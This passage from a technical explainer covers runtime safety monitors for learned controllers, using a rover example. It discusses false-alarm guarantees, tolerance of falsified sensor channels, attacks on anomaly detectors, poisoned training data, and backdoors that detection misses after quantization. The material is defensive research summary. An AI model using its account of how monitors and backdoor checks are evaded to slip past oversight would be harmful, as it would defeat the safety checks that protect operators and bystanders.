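A dangerous period that begins later can be worse, because δ may have risen while the predictions were good. If δ has reached its maximum, just above 1, the method could allow 112 violations in a row, or 5.6 s. If the violations are as severe as possible, the cost-aware version reduces the initial 12 to two, but even one collision is unacceptable.

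The method also needs the correct safety value after every step. The rover doesn't have it in steam, because the sensor that should provide it has failed. Similarly, after the rover stops for an alarm, somebody has to check whether the alarm was justified before the anomaly detector's threshold can adapt. Finally, the proof assumes that there is always a command that satisfies the margin. Wu and colleagues ensure this with a recovery policy such as emergency braking, so the rover would still need its braking rule.

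### False-alarm limits for the whole period of operation

A detector with a fixed false-alarm rate per image will eventually raise a false alarm. Some monitors instead limit the probability of *ever* raising one. The martingale of p-values does this for exchangeable data. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) does it without calibration data, by testing whether a safety proof still applies to the real system.

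A *supermartingale certificate* is the counterpart of a barrier function for a system with random behaviour. It is a function of the state whose expected change in each step must stay below a given limit. In one of the paper's examples, a robot moves 0.01 towards its target in each step or slips back by the same distance. In the model it slips a quarter of the time, so its distance from the target falls by 0.005 per step on average. This proves that the robot eventually arrives. If a slope makes it slip more often, the proof may no longer hold.

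One slip proves nothing, so the monitor accumulates evidence over many steps. It starts with an evidence value of 1 and multiplies it by 1 + λ*W* at each step. The score *W* is −1/4 for a step forward and 3/4 for a slip. The monitor sets the weight λ, between 0 and 1, before each step. With λ = 0.5, a step forward multiplies the evidence value by 0.875 and a slip multiplies it by 1.375.

If the robot slips a quarter of the time, the average factor is exactly 1. By Ville's inequality, the balance then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the monitor raises an alarm at 20. If the robot slips half the time, the balance typically reaches 20 after about 32 steps. The 5% limit holds however the stakes are chosen and however long the robot operates. The monitor must observe the state accurately and have a limit on how far the certificate can fall in one step.

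As with the martingale of p-values, normal operation could empty the account and delay a later alarm. Giacobbe and colleagues therefore set the stake to zero when past scores show no sign of a violation. They also hold back some of the starting balance and use it to open new accounts at regular intervals. In one such schedule, the first account receives 61% of the balance and the hundredth receives 0.006%. The hundredth account must grow much more to trigger an alarm, but because growth is exponential, it takes only about 3.6 times as long as the first.

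The method doesn't limit missed violations, and small violations can take a long time to detect. In a simulated building with 12% heating loss, the best version, which gave more weight to past observations from similar states, detected the problem in all 50 runs after a median of 732 observations. Two versions without this weighting detected nothing in any run. When the researchers weakened another system's controller by 5%, each version raised an alarm in fewer than half of the runs. When they weakened it by 20%, every version raised an alarm in every run, after a median of 1,349 to 2,264 observations, depending on the version.

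The rover makes 20 observations per second, so 732 observations take 37 seconds. Such a monitor is too slow to trigger emergency braking, but it could reveal that worn tyres or a wet floor have made the braking model wrong. The rover could then reduce its speed until somebody checks it.

*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) applies the same idea to models that give a range for each probability, as Skurka and colleagues' models do. The monitor can then test whether the real system's probabilities have left the ranges that a proof depends on.

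### Treating the monitor as an imperfect sensor

Another approach is to accept that the monitor makes errors and calculate the risk they leave. Kaczmarek proposes this in *A Neuromorphic Safety Monitor for Verifiable Runtime Assurance in Stochastic Control Loops* (*Neurocomputing*, 2026). According to Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, the model uses the monitor's measured miss rate, measured false-alarm rate and distribution of detection delays to derive a bound on the probability of failure over a limited period.

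The whole distribution of delays matters, not just the average, because only the slowest alarms come too late for the rover to stop. As a simplified example, suppose the rover meets a dangerous cloud of steam once every ten hours. The detector misses 5% of the clouds, and 2% of its alarms come too late. The rover then fails to stop in time for 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 6.9% of the clouds. If the failures are independent, the probability of at least one such failure in 100 hours, or ten clouds, is 1 − 0.931¹⁰, or 51%.

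The designer can use this calculation to compare improvements. Eliminating late alarms would reduce the risk over 100 hours from 51% to 40%, while halving the miss rate would reduce it to 37%. But the result is only as accurate as the measured rates, which may change with the weather. Al-Eryani adds that the detector has no stable error rate for deliberate tampering.

### Whether acting on an alarm helps

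An alarm can be correct and still not be worth acting on. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) studied this with two neural networks that control a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. In the simulator, the arm had 220 steps for each task. It failed in 262 of 1,562 attempts, every time by running out of steps.

The researchers set each monitor's threshold to produce false alarms in 5% of successful attempts. On new data, one monitor, a neural network that reads the controller's internal values, had an average false-alarm rate of 26.5%. It was tested on new tasks, which probably explains much of the difference. A simpler monitor, which measures the time since the arm last moved noticeably, had false-alarm rates of 7.25% and 7.04% in the two main experiments.

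The simpler monitor also had a high AUC of 0.979, but mostly because failed attempts ran longer. They always lasted 220 steps, while successful ones typically ended after about 100, so counting steps alone gave an AUC of 1.000. When the researchers compared only the early part of each attempt, the monitor's AUC fell to 0.637, not far above the 0.5 of random guessing.

To find out whether intervening could help, the researchers saved the complete state of the simulator and the controller every 8 or 10 steps. They restarted from each saved state several times, either letting the controller continue or first running a short scripted recovery. The script stopped the arm, released the object if necessary and pulled the arm back. The researchers counted a state as recoverable if a cautious estimate of the success probability was at least 50%.

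In one of the main experiments, 14 of 66 failed attempts contained a state from which the controller could have recovered by continuing, and 33 contained a state from which switching to the script would have led to recovery. In another experiment, with a deliberately weakened controller, 51 of 87 failed attempts contained a recoverable state if the controller continued, but only 41 did with the script. Recoverability therefore depends on the fallback as well as on the state. The monitors often raised the alarm after the last recoverable state, but alarms at random times often came too late as well, because that state usually occurred early.

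The researchers then compared the cost of acting on alarms with the cost of ignoring them. Stopping a doomed attempt early saves time, whereas stopping a good one wastes a reset and another attempt. The two effects balance at a false-alarm rate of

*f** = *p*/(1 − *p*) × *d* *c* (*T* − *t*) / (Δ + *C*)

Here *p* is the share of attempts that fail, *d* is the share of failures the monitor detects, *c* is the cost of one step, *T* is the length of a failed attempt, and *t* is the average time of a correct alarm. The denominator is the cost of a false alarm. Δ is the cost of the reset minus the value of the steps saved by stopping, and *C* is the expected cost of completing the task from a fresh start without a monitor.

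For the simpler monitor, 13.7% of attempts failed. The monitor detected 87.9% of these failures, on average at step 133. One step was equivalent to about 0.001 resets, Δ was 0.944 and *C* was 0.297. The formula gives a break-even false-alarm rate of 1.01%, far below the actual 7.25%. Using the monitor increased the effort per completed task by the equivalent of 0.084 resets, or 28%. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would break even at a false-alarm rate of only about 3%.

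None of the monitors reduced the cost in the two main experiments. Running the scripted recovery after an alarm did less harm than a full reset but gave no clear benefit. In an experiment where 34% of attempts failed, one monitor reduced the cost because more of its alarms were correct.

In these simulations, each failure only lost time, but a collision can also require repairs. Suppose an unneeded stop delays the rover by 10 seconds and repairs after a collision take ten hours. Preventing one collision then saves as much time as 3,600 unneeded stops waste. A detector that causes 72 unneeded stops an hour would be worthwhile if it prevented at least one collision every 50 hours. An alarm can prevent a collision only if it leaves enough room to brake, so engineers have to test the detector together with the fallback.

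## When sensors or the detector may be tampered with

Miss rates and false-alarm rates describe random detector errors. Suppose two of the rover's distance sensors are each wrong in 1% of readings. If the errors are independent, both sensors are wrong at once in one reading out of 10,000. But someone who can falsify both sensors' readings can make them wrong exactly when the rover approaches an obstacle, so the measured 1% no longer predicts how often they will fail.

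Calibrated bounds fail for the same reason. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) notes that deliberately altered inputs are not exchangeable with the calibration data, so the guarantee doesn't hold. Robust versions restore the guarantee only for alterations up to a fixed size. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) shows that calibrating on altered inputs makes predictions more reliable under attack, but the designer still has to guess how strong the alterations will be.

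Al-Eryani replaces the error rate with *q*, the number of measurement channels that may be false. A channel is one stream of readings, and a false channel may contain any values.

### Why two distance sensors are not enough

Suppose the rover has two distance sensors, each accurate to within 0.1 m unless somebody has tampered with it. One reads 2.0 m and the other 0.9 m. At least one reading must be false, but we can't tell which from the readings alone.

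A third sensor reads 1.95 m. If at most one sensor is false, it must be the one reading 0.9 m, because if that reading were true, the other two would both be false. The program can use the middle of the three readings without identifying the false sensor. The middle reading is either true or lies between two true ones, so it is accurate to within 0.1 m.

Tolerating *q* false sensors requires 2*q* + 1 sensors in total. Tolerating two therefore takes five, since four could split two against two. The sensors should also work in different ways, because if the same interference affects every sensor in a set of three, *q* is 3 and the middle reading cannot be trusted.

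### The redundancy condition

Few machines measure every quantity several times, but a model of the machine's motion allows some quantities to be calculated from other measurements. A quantity is *observable* from a set of channels if their readings over a short period, together with the known commands, determine it. The rover's speed is observable from its distance readings, but its distance is not observable from its speed readings because they don't show where the rover started.

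Al-Eryani uses a linear model. Leaving out small disturbances, it is

**x**(*k* + 1) = **Ax**(*k*) + **Bu**(*k*)

**y**(*k*) = **Cx**(*k*) + **a**(*k*)

Here **x** is the state, **u** the command and **y** the readings. The false part **a** can be non-zero in at most *q* channels. The safety-relevant quantity is **Hx**, which for the rover would be its distance and speed. Without measurement noise, a monitor that avoids needless takeovers can guarantee safety if and only if **Hx** is still observable after removing any 2*q* channels.

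The factor of 2 arises because the same readings may have two explanations, each with a different set of false channels. Each set contains at most *q* channels, so together they contain at most 2*q*, and both explanations must fit the readings from all the remaining channels. If those readings determine **Hx**, both explanations give the same **Hx**. If they don't, a safe state and an unsafe one can produce identical readings, and no program can tell them apart, however much training data or computing power it has.

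The result rests on several assumptions:

- The readings contain no noise, and the takeover happens without delay.
- The linear model is correct, and nobody has altered the machine itself.
- The same channels remain false throughout.
- The monitor triggers takeover only after **Hx** has left a *trigger set*, a region inside the recoverable set where the network may keep control.
- The untrusted controller can actually steer the machine into the unsafe state that the readings conceal. Only the "only if" half of the result needs this.

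With three distance sensors and one wheel-speed sensor, the rover meets the condition for *q* = 1, because one distance sensor always remains and its successive readings determine the speed. But if noise can throw each reading off by up to 0.1 m, two readings taken 50 ms apart could give a speed that is wrong by up to 4 m/s, twice the rover's actual speed.

Al-Eryani therefore also defines a margin γ, which measures how strongly a change in **Hx** shows up in the remaining readings in the worst case. Avoiding needless takeovers requires

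γ ≥ 2*v* / (τ − τ₀)

where *v* is the largest total noise over the observation period, τ is the level of **Hx** that triggers takeover, and τ₀ is the level up to which the network should keep control. With γ = 0.913 and levels of 0.3 and 0.2, the system can tolerate noise of up to 0.046.

A yes-or-no test of the condition can mislead. When Al-Eryani estimated the model from data, with an error of only 0.14%, the number of tolerable false channels appeared to rise from one to three, while the margin barely changed. A designer should therefore state a minimum margin and check how many false channels the system tolerates at that margin.

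### Where to put trusted sensors

The main example in this work is a mobile-phone network. A learned program balances the load among six cells arranged in a ring, and an overloaded cell counts as unsafe. Six channels come from phones, so phone owners can influence those channels, but the others are counters inside the base stations, which phone owners cannot falsify.

With two such counters, the system tolerates one false channel. With three, it tolerates all six phone channels being false at once, because the counters alone determine the whole state. A better detector could not provide this tolerance, because it would still receive the same ambiguous data.

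The position of the trusted sensors matters too. Two counters in neighbouring cells tolerated two false channels, while two on opposite sides of the ring tolerated only one, because neither counter could detect some imbalances between the two halves. The best positions may differ in other networks, so the designer has to calculate them for each one.

A narrower safety requirement can also help. If only one particular cell must not be overloaded, the system with two counters tolerates two false channels instead of one, and if only the total load matters, it tolerates three. A requirement covering three neighbouring cells brought no gain.

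On the rover, one distance sensor that nobody can influence would be enough for the braking rule, even if every camera image were false. A hypervisor can protect that sensor's readings on their way to the monitor, but it can't prevent interference with the sensor itself.

Agreement among untrusted sources is a poor substitute for a trusted source. Al-Eryani tested a monitor that rates software agents by how well their reports match. It detected an agent that was wrong, but during the simulated attack every agent reasoned correctly from false data. No rating fell below 0.48, even as the network became overloaded.

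### Acting on the worst consistent state

A monitor can keep the system safe even where the redundancy condition fails. It computes every state that fits the readings if at most *q* channels are false, and triggers takeover if any of these states lies outside the trigger set. The true state is among them as long as *q* and the noise limit are correct. With this monitor, more redundancy reduces the number of needless stops.

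If two sensors read 2.0 m and 0.9 m, such a monitor would subtract the 0.1 m error from the lower reading, assume a distance of 0.8 m and brake. If the obstacle was really 2.0 m away, the stop was needless, and anyone who can falsify one sensor could cause such stops at will. With a third sensor, the worst consistent distance is at most 0.2 m below the true one, so the rover brakes at most 0.2 m early.

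Al-Eryani simulated several monitors under the same attack without measurement noise. A load deviation above 1 is unsafe.

| Monitor's rule | Takeover | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Believe one consistent state, which the attacker selects | Never | 52.9 |
| Take over as soon as the consistent states disagree | Step 5 | 0.23 |
| Act on the worst consistent state | Step 13 | 0.58 |
| Act on the worst consistent state, but use outdated estimates | Step 18 | 18.5 |

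The last monitor failed because the calculation estimates the state at the start of the observation period. The program has to use the model to carry this estimate forward to the current time before checking it.

Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025) tested the same principle on a real drone in *Secure Safety Filter*. Their filter receives two copies of the drone's horizontal position and speed through eight channels, one of which may be false. Every 50 ms, it leaves out each channel in turn and calculates which states fit the other seven. It then chooses the command closest to the proposed one that is safe for all these states. If no such command exists, it sends a hover command.

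The researchers falsified a position channel in four ways. With an ordinary safety filter, the drone left its permitted 6 by 6 m area in three of the four cases. After they switched on the new filter, the drone returned and resumed its route, although in one case it stayed further from one edge than necessary. However, both sets of readings were copies from the same flight controller, so they differed only by the falsification. With independent sensors, noise would make a small falsification harder to recognise. The proof also assumes that a safe command always exists.

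Eight combinations are manageable, but if five of 20 channels may be false, there are 15,504. This could be too many for a small processor, and *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) looks for a way to enforce the same condition with less computation.

None of these methods prevents an attacker from provoking stops. Someone who can influence the neural network can steer the machine to the edge of the trigger set, which forces the monitor to take over. The result is a visible loss of service instead of a hidden safety failure, which is usually better. But the safety of the stop itself becomes more important, because an attacker may choose where it happens.

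### When every reading is true

An attacker may also create a real danger without tampering with the sensors. A cryptographic signature can show that a reading came from the right sensor, but not whether somebody caused the conditions that the sensor measured.

Al-Eryani simulated this by adding genuine phone traffic to one cell. The monitor measured the true load and triggered takeover correctly each time. The fallback controller kept the network safe with up to two extra sessions per period but failed with five, because it lacked the authority to shed that much load.

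The rover has a similar limit. If somebody pushes a trolley towards it faster than the braking rule allows for, the rover may be hit even if the sensors and the monitor work perfectly. Extra sensors won't help. The designer has to state the largest disturbance the fallback can handle, and then strengthen the fallback or restrict where the rover operates.

### Detectors and altered sensor data

A detector can still reveal tampering not designed to evade it. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) inserted false sensor readings and commands into recordings from a simulated chemical process and a real test facility cooled by liquid sodium. Most of the false values stayed within the plant's normal range. The 11 detectors were limited to a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, or about three false alarms a day at one decision every 30 seconds.

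The best of four classical statistical detectors flagged every altered sample for six of seven types of disturbance on the simulator and seven of nine on the real facility. The better of two neural detectors flagged at least 89% of samples for two types on the simulator, but never more than 12% on the real facility. No detector recognised old readings replayed in place of live ones. On the rover, a rule that compares the change in distance with the wheel speed could catch replayed distances if the wheel readings are genuine.

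One detector measured only how fast the readings changed. It could not detect a constant offset, and it gave a frozen sensor a lower anomaly score than a working one. Detectors that compare readings with their usual levels easily detected the frozen sensor, so a designer should combine detectors that measure different things.

The facility ran almost entirely in a steady state, and Blakely expects neural detectors to do better on processes that change a lot, as a rover's surroundings do. The disturbances did not adapt to the detectors, so a determined attacker would probably have more success against all of them.

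### Compressed and tampered detectors

Quantization doesn't appear to make a network more resistant to altered inputs. *AERIAL* (Rehman and Shafique, 2026) tested small networks that recognise imagined movements from brain signals. One network chose correctly among four movements 57% of the time. Small, deliberate changes to the input reduced its accuracy to about 23%, slightly below chance. The result was almost the same for an 8-bit version and for a version with half its connections removed. With 70% of the connections removed, the changes made little difference, but only because accuracy on unaltered signals had already fallen to 26%.

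*David and Goliath* (2024) found that, in networks for microcontrollers, cleaning up the inputs helps only against small alterations. Defences built into the training continued to work after quantization. These networks are classifiers, so the results don't carry over directly to anomaly detectors.

An attacker can also tamper with the data used to train the detector. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, mixed recordings of attacks into the supposedly normal training data for a water-treatment plant. They measured the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and is 1 for a perfect detector. An autoencoder for sequences scored highest when trained on clean data, at 0.88, but contamination equal to 1% of the training data cut its score to 0.44. A simple method based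 on principal component analysis, which describes normal data by a few typical combinations of readings, scored 0.81 when trained on clean data and never lost more than 0.05 with contamination.

The researchers set all thresholds using clean data, so tampering that also reached the calibration set could do more damage. Engineers should protect the calibration set as well.

An attacker could also plant a *backdoor* in a network, a hidden behaviour that a particular input pattern triggers. In a small test on image classifiers, *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) reports that methods for finding backdoors succeeded in two of ten trials at full precision and in none after 8-bit quantization, although the backdoors still worked more than 99% of the time. It is therefore a mistake to check only the compressed network, and a clean result at full precision is also weak evidence that the network has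 no backdoor.

### How quickly a detector notices an attack

Roy, Talukder and Alam (2026), in *Neuromorphic Continual Learning for Sequential Deployment of Nuclear Plant Monitoring Systems*, trained a spiking network on data from a laboratory system with a boiler, a turbine and a water-treatment unit. The network detected all 25 attacks tested, with a mean delay of 0.6 s, a median of 0 s and a maximum of 16 s. The single 16 s delay accounts for nearly all of the mean, since 16/25 is 0.64.

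These figures are probably optimistic. The network was trained on labelled attacks from the same recordings used to test it, and none of the attacks were designed to deceive it. The delay results don't include a false-alarm rate, and a detector that raises many false alarms will also seem fast. Each decision covers 50 seconds of data, so if the researchers counted the delay from the start of that window, the real delay could be up to 49 s longer. They also ran the network in simulation on a graphics processor, not on a neuromorphic chip.

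A boiler changes slowly enough that a delay of several seconds is acceptable. At 2 m/s, the rover would need 3.1 m to stop safely with a total delay of 0.6 s. It would travel 32 m in 16 s. A detector that takes 16 s could warn an operator that somebody is tampering with the rover, but the braking rule would have to prevent the collision.
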